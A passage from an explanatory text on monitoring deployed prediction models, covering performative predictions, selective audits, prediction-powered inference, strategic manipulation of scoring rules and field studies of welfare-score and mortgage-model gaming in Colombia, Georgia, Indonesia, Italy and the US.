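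The proof behind D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome is the same before and after deployment. If menu prices rise by 5%, the variants trained on the old prices all still estimate around 500,000 euros for a restaurant with 50 seats, so they agree with each other even though they are all wrong.

Without outcomes, no method can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs keep the same distribution, because the available data look the same whether or not the relation has changed. In Solozobov's experiment with about 590,000 card transactions, a combination of indirect indicators detected every simulated drift that involved the inputs and none that left them unchanged. Fraudsters can exploit this limit by changing their methods while keeping their transactions similar to ordinary ones.

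### When the estimate changes the outcome

True values that arrive on time can also mislead if somebody has acted on the estimate. Suppose a hospital's model correctly estimates the risk each patient would face without special treatment. Doctors get a warning for every patient above 20%, and the treatment they then give halves the risk.

| | Patients | Average estimate | Expected events | Actual events | Observed-to-expected ratio |
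|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 450 | 1.00 |
| Warning | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| All | 10,000 | 8.5% | 850 | 650 | 0.76 |

If the hospital mistook the overall ratio of 0.76 for ordinary drift and multiplied all estimates by it, patients with an estimated risk between 20% and 26% would drop below the warning limit and lose a treatment that was working. Their risk would then return to the model's original estimate.

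The table also suggests that the hospital can recognise the problem by comparing patients just above and just below the warning limit. A general fall in risk lowers the ratio for all patients, while warnings lower it only for those above the limit. If patients with estimates around 19% have events at a rate of 19%, but those with estimates around 21% have them at a rate of 11%, the treatment is the likely reason. Good doctors will also treat patients who look ill but have no warning, which makes the comparison less clear.

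The most reliable method would be to withhold a small share of warnings at random and see what happens to those patients, but a hospital can rarely justify this when the treatment works. Researchers use the term performativity for predictions that change what they predict. Feng and colleagues (2024) treat monitoring such models as a problem of cause and effect. Nguyen and colleagues object that this approach requires operators to know which variables cause which, and they usually don't.

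### Outcomes known only for selected cases

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. If its model wrongly rejects good borrowers, no later data will reveal the mistake. The tax office would have a similar problem without random audits. If inspectors visited only suspicious restaurants, they would find large positive gaps. If the office relied on owners' appeals, it would hear mainly from those whose estimates were too high.

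The operator can sometimes correct for the selection by weighting each audit by the number of businesses it represents. Suppose the city has 1,000 cafés and 1,000 full restaurants, and inspectors audit 50 cafés and 150 full restaurants, chosen at random within each group. The average gap is 2% for cafés and 6% for full restaurants. The plain average over all 200 audits is 5%, which is too high because full restaurants are overrepresented. Each audited café represents 20 businesses and each audited full restaurant about 6.7, and weighting the audits by these numbers gives the correct average of 4%.

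This works only if the chance of an audit depends on recorded details and is above zero for every type of case, so the bank can't use it for applicants it always rejects. Selection that depends on the unknown value itself is a worse problem. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found that when the chance of observing a house price depended on the price itself, every method they tested gave biased results, including a plain analysis of the observed prices.

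The estimates themselves can cause this kind of selection. Suppose the model's estimates for 100 restaurants are 20% too high, and the extra tax drives them out of business before anyone audits them. Their gaps of −20% would have lowered the city-wide average by one percentage point, but the restaurants are no longer in the register, so the model seems more accurate than it was.

### Combining a small random audit with all the estimates

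Random audits avoid most of these problems, and an operator can get more out of each one by combining it with the model's estimates for all the cases nobody audited. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. For an average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians have long used:

average turnover = average estimate for all restaurants + average of (audited turnover − estimate) for the audited restaurants

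Suppose the model estimates an average turnover of 500,000 euros for all 2,000 restaurants, and the 100 audited restaurants turn over an average of 15,000 euros more than the model estimated for them. The corrected average is then 515,000 euros. This result is unbiased however bad the model is, because the correction removes the model's average error.

The combination is more precise than the audits alone because the model's errors vary less than turnover itself. Let the standard deviation be 100,000 euros for the errors and 250,000 for turnover. With 100 audits, the 95% margins are

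- audits alone: 1.96 × 250,000 / √100 = 49,000 euros
- audits and estimates: 1.96 × 100,000 / √100 = 20,000 euros

To reach the smaller margin with audits alone, the office would need 625 of them by this formula, or about 500 if it allows for the fact that it draws from only 2,000 restaurants. (If it had estimates for only a sample of restaurants, the chance variation in the average estimate would widen the margin slightly.)

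This helps the office forecast its revenue, but not detect drift. The correction of 15,000 euros is simply the average gap in euros, and its standard error is still about 2% of turnover. A model's own estimates contain no additional information about its average error. For that, the office needs a second estimate of each restaurant's turnover, for example from card payments:

average error = average of (card estimate − model estimate) for all restaurants + average of (audited turnover − card estimate) for the audited restaurants

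If the card estimates average 530,000 euros and are 15,000 too high in the audited restaurants, the average error is 30,000 − 15,000 = 15,000 euros, a gap of about 3%. The card estimates don't have to be right. If customers switch from cash to cards, the estimates rise in all restaurants, including the audited ones, and the second term removes the excess.

If the card estimates have individual errors of 10% instead of the model's 20%, the standard error of the average gap falls from 2% to 1%. The office can use this in two ways. It can keep its 100 audits a quarter and find a 2% gap in about three quarters instead of seven. Or it can do only 25 audits with the same precision as before, which saves 150,000 euros a quarter. (Random audits may also deter owners from hiding seats, and fewer audits would weaken that effect.)

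*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines the method with alarms that stay valid however often the operator checks them. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs and gave the monitor one photograph with its true label and 15 without at each step. A second, larger model supplied provisional labels for those 15. The classifier's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760. Using the true labels alone raised one at about step 800, and a method without true labels never raised one. The provisional labels shortened the delay by about a fifth.

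The benefit depends on the quality of the second model. When the researchers monitored a question-answering language model, its error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came on average at step 509 when a small model supplied the labels, and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did.

Bad estimates can make the result less precise than audits alone. Song and colleagues give the condition for a gain when audited cases are a small part of the total. With M for the estimate and T for the true value, it is

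Var(M) < 2 Cov(T, M)

If estimates and true values vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5 for the estimates to make the result more precise than audits alone. *PPI++* (2023) reduces the risk of losing precision by multiplying the estimates by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. Poor estimates get a weight near zero, so the result stays close to that of the audits alone. With the best weight, the number of audits needed is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation.

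| Correlation | Audits needed to match 100 audits alone |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.87 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 10 |

For monitoring, the relevant correlation is between the model's predicted and actual errors, which is 0.87 in the card payments example. The savings are small unless the second estimate is good, and the operator also has to pay for that estimate.

The table assumes that the office knows the best weight, but estimating it from a few audits adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates that, for normally distributed data, one version of the method helps only if the correlation is above about 0.14 with 100 audits, or about 0.58 with 10.

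As in a ratio study, the office must not check the model on the cases used to build it. Song and colleagues found that using the same houses for both made the confidence intervals too narrow. An office with few audits can divide them into, say, five parts and correct each part with a model built on the other four.

Finally, the sample has to stay random after the draw. Suppose 10 of the 100 restaurants cannot produce their books, and their average gap is 30% while the other 90 have none. The true average in the sample is 3%, but the completed audits give zero. Card data cannot fully replace the missing books if those 10 restaurants take mostly cash. Inspectors therefore have to pursue every restaurant they draw. If some are still missing, the office can calculate how large the average gap would be if all of them were hiding turnover.

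## How the measured can learn and exploit an estimator's errors

The tax office pays 2,000 euros per audit to find out how far its estimate of a restaurant's turnover is from the true figure. Each owner already knows the error for their own restaurant, even without knowing the formula, because they know their true turnover and the tax bill shows the estimate.

### How the error pattern becomes known

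A single comparison doesn't show why an estimate is wrong. In the earlier example, cafés turn over 8,000 euros per seat while the model uses 10,000, so it overestimates the average café by 25%. With individual errors of 20%, one café owner can't tell whether the model overestimates all cafés or only theirs. An accountant with 20 café clients can tell, because the standard error of their average is 4.5%. The accountant can then advise the cafés to appeal and the full restaurants to keep quiet.

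Repeated estimates reveal the formula. An owner who reports one seat fewer and sees the estimate fall by 10,000 euros has learned how much the model adds per seat, and can tell others.

Sometimes the operator has to publish the rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point to the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. They also found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". They cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts.

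Keeping an estimator's rule secret gives limited protection. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues note that a model's details may leak and that outsiders can often work them out from its decisions.

### What people do with the knowledge

Input manipulation means changing the estimator's inputs without changing the true value in the same proportion, for example by hiding seats. It can be legal. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents could respond by filling the attic with unread books.

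Selection against the model means entering or leaving the measured pool depending on whether the estimator's error is in one's favour. Suppose the tax office lets owners choose, at no cost, to pay tax on their audited books instead of the estimate. Every owner whose estimate is too high switches, and the rest stay. With individual errors of 20%, those who stay pay 16% too little on average, and the office loses 8 million euros a year. This happens even though nobody has lied and the model was right on average for the full list of restaurants.

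Selective appeal has a similar effect. If owners appeal whenever the estimate is more than 10% above their turnover, about 31% will do so. The office corrects each of these estimates to the true figure, and its revenue falls by 7 million euros. Each correction makes one estimate more accurate, but the total becomes less accurate because owners whose estimates are too low don't appeal.

Real improvement changes the true value along with the input. A borrower who pays off debts gets a better credit score and is also less likely to default. In the restaurant example, if an owner really removes ten seats and loses a fifth of the customers, the actual and estimated turnover are both 400,000 euros. The model has not drifted, even though the tax has changed the owner's behaviour.

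### Hiding two seats

At a tax rate of 10%, each hidden seat saves the owner 1,000 euros a year. Each additional seat is harder to hide, so suppose that hiding m seats costs 250m² euros for storage and moving furniture before an inspection.

| Seats hidden | Tax saved | Cost of hiding | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,250 | 750 |
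| 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

An owner does best by hiding two seats, which lowers the estimate by 20,000 euros, or 4% for the average restaurant. If half of the restaurants do this, the average gap is 2% and the treasury loses 2 million euros a year. The owners keep only half of that money and spend the other half on hiding seats.

The cumulative chart described earlier would detect this gap after about seven quarters. The obvious correction is to add 10,000 euros to every estimate, which restores the average.

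| | True turnover | Estimate before | Estimate after | Tax after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest owner | 500,000 | 500,000 | 510,000 | 1,000 too much |
| Owner who hides two seats | 500,000 | 480,000 | 490,000 | 1,000 too little |

The average gap is now zero, so the chart raises no further alarm. But the honest owners, who paid the right amount before, now pay too much, while the others still pay too little. Owners also have as much reason to hide seats as before, because each hidden seat still saves them 1,000 euros.

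The honest owners may therefore start hiding seats too. If all of them do, and the office adds another 10,000 euros, every estimate is right again. No owner gains anything, but each spends 1,000 euros a year on hiding seats, because any owner who stopped would pay 2,000 euros more in tax.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have studied this problem mainly for yes-or-no decisions. Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game in two moves:

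1. The "Jury" publishes a rule f, which accepts a case (+1) or rejects it (−1).
2. The "Contestant", who has features x, may change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and receives f(y) − c(x, y).

Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 to the Contestant, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected changes features only if reaching some accepted set of features y costs less than 2. The Jury wants its decision to match what the Contestant's original features deserved. It moves first, so it can choose a rule that accounts for the Contestant's response.

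Suppose a school wants pupils whose homes had at least 100 books before their families bought any to qualify, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to any family. If the school sets the minimum at 100, every family with 61 to 99 books will buy enough to reach it. If it sets the minimum at 139, a family with 100 books needs 39 more and buys them, but a family with 99 needs 40 and doesn't. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but many of their parents had to buy books they won't read.

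This works because books cost every family the same. If a place is worth the price of 80 books to a rich family, that family can start with only 60 and still get in. A higher cutoff would keep that family out, but it would also exclude poorer families with 100 books.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for what they call separable costs:

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

In this formula, the cost of changing features depends on one number for the starting point and one for the destination. The book example fits, since buying books costs money and getting rid of them is free. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that the formula is unrealistic in general because, for any two sets of features, it makes the change free in at least one direction. A restaurant choosing between hiding seats and misreporting its opening hours would incur some cost either way.

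For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the weaker goal of a locally optimal rule.

### Retraining against people who respond

Most operators don't solve such a game. They retrain the model on new data whenever its errors grow. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when this process settles down. They write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that appear once the operator uses that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a case Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

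θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, for cases Z from D(θ*)

In words, it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β, where

- ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data
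- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be above zero.

When the model estimates a single average with squared error, β and γ are equal and the condition becomes ε < 1, meaning that people's response must be smaller than the change in the model that caused it.

Suppose the office corrects the restaurants' rate per seat each year instead of adding a fixed sum. It divides total audited turnover by total recorded seats, and half of the owners then decide how many seats to hide, given the new rate. The rate starts at 10,000 euros, rises to 10,204 and settles at 10,208. If hiding costs a tenth as much, the rate rises to 12,500, 13,333 and 13,636 euros in the first three years and settles at about 13,820, as shown in the second column below.

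| At the stable rate | Hiding costs 250m² | Hiding costs 25m² |
|---|---|---|
| Seats hidden, by half the owners | 2 | 28 |
| Estimate for an honest owner | 510,000 | 691,000 |
| Estimate for an owner who hides seats | 490,000 | 309,000 |
| Average estimate | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Both rates are stable and give the right total. When hiding is cheap, however, the estimates are 38% too high for honest owners and 38% too low for the others. An operator therefore can't conclude that the individual estimates are accurate just because retraining has settled.

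Retraining may also never settle on a stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so repeated retraining would make the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and each would be wrong. A traffic app could face a similar problem if drivers avoided every road where it predicted a jam. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, periodic retraining against people who manipulate their data sometimes converged slowly or not at all.

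### Why differences in ability destroy information

If every owner hides two seats, the office can correct the estimates, but if only half do, it can't tell which ones to correct. A record of 48 seats may come from an honest owner with 48 or from one with 50 who hides two. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, make this difference between people the centre of their model. Each person has a natural action η, which is what the data would show without manipulation, and a gaming ability γ (not the curvature above). The operator sees only

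x = η + mβγ

where β is the weight that the operator's rule gives to x, and m measures how easy x is to manipulate in general. As Frankel and Kartik's slides, *Improving Information*, explain, gaming ability can reflect skill, how much a person gains from a better result, or willingness to cheat.

If γ were the same for everyone, manipulation would add the same amount to every x and the operator could subtract it. When γ varies, a high x may come from a high η or from a talent for manipulation. If η and γ are uncorrelated, the share of the variation in x that reflects η is

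Var(η) / (Var(η) + m²β² Var(γ))

A larger weight β makes manipulation more rewarding, so this share falls. In an illustration by Frankel and Kartik, the best weight without manipulation is 1, but with repeated retraining the weight settles at 0.7. The next table shows the resulting accuracy, with the rule's constant set so that the average is right.

| Weight β | Variation in x that reflects η | Average squared error, relative to Var(η) |
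|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores manipulation) | 53% | 87% |
| 0.7 (retraining settles) | 70% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 27% |

The error is lowest at a weight of about 0.6, so retraining doesn't arrive at the most accurate rule. But at 0.6, a new regression would give a weight of about 0.76, and an operator who retrained this way would end up back at 0.7.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, add that a second user of the same data can make the data worse for the first. If an insurer also started charging restaurants by registered seats, restaurants would save more by hiding a seat, and the tax office's records would become less accurate.

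Data can become more informative when the stakes rise. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2023) studied a Brazilian school test that universities adopted for admissions at different times. Similar students therefore took it either as a low-stakes check on schools or as an entrance exam for top universities, depending on where and when they finished school. The gap in scores between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, which is consistent with wealthy families paying for test preparation. But the 2024 version reports that the scores also became more informative about how students later did at university.

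This may be because the ability to prepare for a test also helps at university, so a score that partly measures preparation is still useful. Hidden seats are not useful to the tax office in this way, because skill at hiding them does not indicate turnover.

### Subprime mortgages

The best-known field evidence comes from US subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults. After 2000, lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. Investors priced each loan using the details they received, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value.

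Suppose two applicants look identical on paper, but the loan officer learns that one is likely to lose their job. A lender that keeps its loans will reject that applicant, but one that can sell both loans at the same price has no reason to do so, or even to ask about the job. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found that lenders selected against the model in this way in loans from 1997 to 2006. Among borrowers with similar reported details, those who received loans became worse risks over time in ways that nobody reported.

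The figures below come from an earlier version, *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009). In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped using other information. Rajan and colleagues built a default model on loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans, and applied it to loans from later years, when lenders sold about 70%. The table shows defaults within two years.

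| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The model's predictions fell by half between 2001 and 2004, partly because average credit scores rose, but actual defaults fell much less.

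The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the home's value, and little proof of income, where a loan officer's private knowledge matters most. Among 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose credit scores were 70 points higher. As a check, Rajan and colleagues used a model built on data from earlier years to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000. Lenders' incentives had hardly changed over that period, and the average error was close to zero.

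Falling house prices explain part of the later errors. A model updated every year had an error of 15.1 percentage points for 2006 loans. Giving the model the actual change in house prices over the following two years reduced that error to 6.1 points, but made little difference for loans from 2001 to 2004.

Interest rates for people with the same credit score became more alike. If cheaper funding had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, those rates should have become more varied, to reflect the wider range of risks. Rajan and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had inflated their credit scores. Inflated scores should drop soon after the loan, but drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, for whom the model's errors were smaller.

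### Model failure without securitisation

Kiefer and Mayock (2020) challenge this explanation in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the US agency that insures bank deposits (FDIC). Using data on all types of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, they trained a model on each year's loans and tested it on every other year's. Private firms' securitisation of mortgages largely collapsed around 2008, so if it had been the main cause, later models should have been reliable.

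The models also failed after 2008, in both directions. For home-purchase loans, a model built on 2007 loans overestimated defaults in all other years by 12% to 363%, while a model built on 2015 loans underestimated defaults on 2007 loans by more than 84%. Even a one-year gap could produce a large error, as a model built on 2006 loans underestimated defaults on 2007 loans by 37%.

Kiefer and Mayock also gave the models the house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment that actually followed. The 2006 model still missed 12% of defaults on 2007 home purchases and 32% on refinanced loans, and the 2009 model overestimated defaults on 2015 purchases by 42%. Random forests usually did worse. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how a borrower's details at the start of the loan relate to later events that trigger default, such as a fall in income.

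These results show that a large error is weak evidence of exploitation, because changes in the economy alone can cause one. Overestimates are especially hard to blame on lenders who gain by making loans look safe. But Kiefer and Mayock don't rule out exploitation before 2008. Their data begin in 2004, after the gap in the subprime study had grown for three years. House prices were rising in those years, which should have kept defaults low, although unemployment also rose after the 2001 recession. Lenders continued to sell many mortgages through government-backed agencies after 2008, so the later period doesn't clearly show what happens when lenders keep their loans. The stronger evidence for exploitation in the subprime study is where the errors occurred and when they began.

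### Signs of exploitation

An average gap of 2% could come from higher menu prices or from hidden seats. The two explanations make different predictions:

| | Menu prices rise by about 2% | Half the owners hide two seats |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the gap | When prices rise | After owners learn how the model uses seats |
| Seats on site and in the register | Agree | Differ |
| Average gap if the tax rate doubles | 2% | 4% |

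A gap that opens soon after the operator publishes its rule suggests exploitation. But operators often publish a rule when they introduce a new model or form, and that change can cause a gap by itself. Exploitation can also build up slowly as advisers pass on what they have learned, and then it looks like ordinary drift. If the rule has a cut-off, unusually many cases just on the favourable side also suggest exploitation.

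Exploitation should also affect the inputs that are easiest to change. In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard different phone behaviors were to change by paying people to change them. Outgoing calls and messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and text messages were easier than calls. Simple measures, such as average call length, were easier to change than complex ones, such as how much call length varied. Manipulation is therefore a more plausible cause when a lender's model drifts because people send more texts than when it drifts because they receive more calls. Easily changed inputs can also shift for innocent reasons, such as a phone company lowering its prices.

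The third row of the table concerns the stakes. At a tax rate of 20%, each hidden seat saves 2,000 euros, so the best choice is to hide four, and the average gap doubles. But ordinary price rises don't depend on the tax rate. The bank loans described earlier fit this pattern, because banks with little capital reported lower risks, especially on large loans. In the subprime study, the gap grew as lenders sold more of their loans, but house prices and lending standards were changing too.

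Audits of turnover are often too imprecise for such comparisons. Suppose half of the city pays tax at 5% instead of 10%. Owners there would hide one seat instead of two, so the average gap would be 1% instead of 2%. With a full year's audits, about 200 in each half, the standard error of the difference is 2 points. Reducing it to half a point would take 3,200 audits in each half, more than the whole city has restaurants. Counting seats is far more precise, because turnover varies for many reasons but the number of seats on site should match the register. If inspectors visited 50 restaurants unannounced and found every seat, they would expect about 25 of the restaurants to have two more seats than registered.

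## What happened when scoring rules became known

Researchers who study a welfare or tax scheme can rarely recheck its inputs. But many of these schemes have a cut-off, and the number of cases on each side of it can reveal manipulation.

### The bunching test

Suppose the tax office exempts restaurants with fewer than 30 seats. Nothing else about the restaurant trade changes abruptly between 29 and 30 seats, so the register should contain about as many restaurants with 27 to 29 seats as with 30 to 32. If it contains 60 and 20 instead of about 40 each, roughly 20 owners have probably moved their seat counts below 30. The difference of 40 is about 4.5 times its standard error, √(60 + 20) ≈ 9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

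The number of cases usually rises or falls gradually along the scale. Researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the two curves at that point. Economists call a pile-up of cases on the favourable side "bunching".

A jump can have other causes:

- The formula may produce some scores more often than others, or people may round their answers.
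- People may really change. An owner who removes two seats to get below 30 has told the truth.
- Officials may have changed whom they measure, although this rarely causes a break exactly at the cut-off.
- People just above the cut-off may ask for a second measurement, while those just below it keep quiet.

The test can also miss manipulation. An owner who reports 20 seats instead of 50 adds nothing to the jump, because both numbers are far from the line. The jump also doesn't show who changed the data.

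### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began to score households for poverty, mainly to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Such a score is called a proxy means test, and according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods with about 24 questions on utilities, housing, education and demographics, including income. A computer program combined the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less qualified. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality decided when to hold the interviews and processed the answers itself.

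Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp jump appeared at the cut-off when local officials received the formula. The figures below come from an earlier version (Camacho and Conover, 2010), which covers about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003.

The government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet some time after July 1997. In each year from 1994 to 1997, the estimated jump at 47 was between 0.02 and 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. It rose to 0.87 in 1998 and 1.21 in 1999, and peaked at 1.68 in 2001. These figures appear to be percentage points. On a 100-point scale, each point holds about 1% of scores on average, so a jump of 1.68 is very large.

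Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the jump at 47. They worked through about 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula does not produce the jump. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where people had nothing to gain from their answers. Those scores showed no jump either, even in 2003, when the official scores had a large one. A recession in 1999 made more people poor, but it can't explain a break exactly at the cut-off. The interviewers also did not shift noticeably towards poorer neighbourhoods.

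Officials did much of the manipulating. In most cases the recorded answers produced the recorded score, so somebody had changed the answers and let the program calculate the score from them. Camacho and Conover looked for families in the same municipality and month with identical results on all four parts of the score. In the places where this was most common, they flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% were below the cut-off, compared with half of people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

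One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but were all recorded with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk appeared on every record. Households could hardly have arranged this themselves. The case also shows the limits of the bunching test, because false scores of 31 do not add to the jump at 47.

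Local politicians had a motive, since people who received benefits might vote for them or their party. Before the formula came out, many residents thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. Afterwards, the jump at 47 was larger where elections were more competitive. In the six months before an election, the jump was about 0.18 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation of competition. This link did not appear in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. The timing supports the political explanation, but the effect is modest and the estimate uses only 132 observations.

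Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

The release of the formula may not be the only cause. Residents were also learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, so politicians had more to gain from lowering scores. Both changes happened around the same time, and the data can't separate their effects. In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a study by Bottia and colleagues that found individuals manipulating the second version too.

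### Georgia's social assistance score

In Georgia, households themselves were responsible. The country has paid its main poverty benefit according to a proxy means test since 2015, and the payment falls in steps as the score rises. The largest step is at 65,000. At 2019 rates, a family of four lost 120 lari a month (about 42 dollars) by scoring just above it, compared with 40 lari at each of the two previous steps, 57,000 and 60,000. A household that disagrees with its score can request another interview after a year.

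*Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) used records of every interview from April 2015 to June 2019. Households' first scores were distributed smoothly across all three steps. Their final scores, after any new interviews, were bunched just below 65,000 but still smooth at 57,000 and 60,000. One would expect this if people respond to how much they stand to gain.

About 10% of households just below 65,000 asked for a new interview, compared with 30% just above it. Interviews that the agency started, for example after a birth or a new job, showed no such jump.

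Because the agency kept both the first and last scores, its records also allow a rare check of the bunching test. Two versions of the test estimated that 11% and 13% of households were missing from just above the line. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimated directly that 12% had moved below it by requesting an interview.

However, a request for a new interview doesn't prove cheating. Selective appeal, described in the previous section, can produce the same pattern even if everyone tells the truth. Only households just above the line have a reason to ask again, and some of their second scores will be lower by chance.

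The kinds of assets that disappeared between interviews suggest that more than chance was involved. McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared households that had asked for a new interview with households that the agency had re-interviewed for its own reasons. Livestock disappeared more often from the records of households that had asked, but there was no such difference for land and house quality, which are much harder to hide. The records don't show whether people hid their animals or sold them, and a family that had really lost its only cow would also have had a good reason to ask for a new interview.

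The households most likely to respond to the cut-off were rural and somewhat poorer than others with similar scores. They risked having their benefits suspended for at least a year if an interviewer found their information unreliable, but close to half of the requests led to a higher benefit.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate the cost at about 109,000 lari a month, nearly all of it in additional benefits. That is 25% of what the government originally paid to households with first scores between 65,000 and 70,000, but a much smaller share of spending on the whole programme, because poorer households receive more. Some of the money may have gone to families whose first score really was too high.

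### Indonesia's experiment with asset questions

The Colombian and Georgian studies concern reported answers, but a poverty score could do more lasting damage if people stopped buying useful things to look poor. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested whether this happens in Indonesia, where the government interviews about 25 million households every three or four years to decide who gets benefits. If households fully understood the system, the prospect of losing benefits would act like a tax of about 15% on what they consume.

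The researchers arranged for the 2015 census to ask different questions in different provinces, chosen at random from all 34:

- Households answered a question either about flat-screen televisions or about the number of rooms in their home.
- They also answered a question either about active SIM cards for mobile phones or about having a modern toilet.

Officials had explained at village meetings that the census would determine who received benefits. They kept the formula secret, so households had no way of knowing that it didn't use any of the four new questions. Most asset questions also return from one census to the next. A family that answered the television question could therefore expect it to matter in future.

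Banerjee and colleagues measured the response in a separate national survey, which covers about 300,000 households and is not used to decide benefits. In March 2016, households in provinces with the television question were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. About 11% of all households reported owning one, so this was a reduction of about 15%. By March 2017, the difference was 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant. The other three questions had no detectable effect in either year.

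Televisions may have stood out because they are easy to hide and few poor families own one. According to the researchers' reconstruction of the formula, denying that they owned a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points. For the other three items, the increase was between 3.5 and 7 points.

Retailers' figures covering 85–90% of the market showed no fall in television sales in the provinces with the television question. To explain the change in reported ownership so soon after the census, sales would have had to drop by 61%, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the effect therefore came from a change in what people told the interviewers. Phone companies' records showed no significant fall in SIM cards, but those estimates are too imprecise to exclude a fairly large one.

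These results suggest that scoring an item does not always lead to large distortions. Even the change in reporting was small relative to the whole programme. If 1.7% of households had denied owning a television in a census that counted it, and each had raised its chance of a benefit by 12 percentage points, about 0.2% of households would have gained a benefit by lying.

The experiment has limits. It measured answers in a survey that didn't affect benefits, and people may lie more when money depends on the answer. It also added only two questions to a long list, so it can't show how much households already misreported the assets census questions had covered for years. Banerjee and colleagues point out that simple public rules, such as giving money to everyone with a thatched roof, may cause more distortion than a complicated secret formula.

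### Italy's Sector Studies

The Italian scheme is the closest real counterpart to the restaurant tax. From 1998, the tax authority used a statistical model for each line of business to predict the revenue of small firms and self-employed people with revenue of up to 5.2 million euros a year. The inputs included a firm's costs, staff, equipment, premises and location. Firms paid tax on what they declared, and the authority used the prediction to help decide whom to audit. A firm that declared at least the predicted revenue was exempt from audits under the scheme, although the authority could still audit it for other reasons.

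Firms knew their predicted revenue before they filed. A free program called Gerico calculated it from their data, so owners could adjust their declarations.

Announcing an audit rule can raise or lower what people declare. Suppose the tax office predicts a turnover of 500,000 euros for each of three restaurants and taxes whatever the owners declare. While the audit rule is secret, each owner hides 100,000 euros. The office then announces that it will audit a smaller share of owners who declare at least 500,000 euros and a larger share of those who declare less.

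| True turnover | Declared, rule secret | Declared, rule known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
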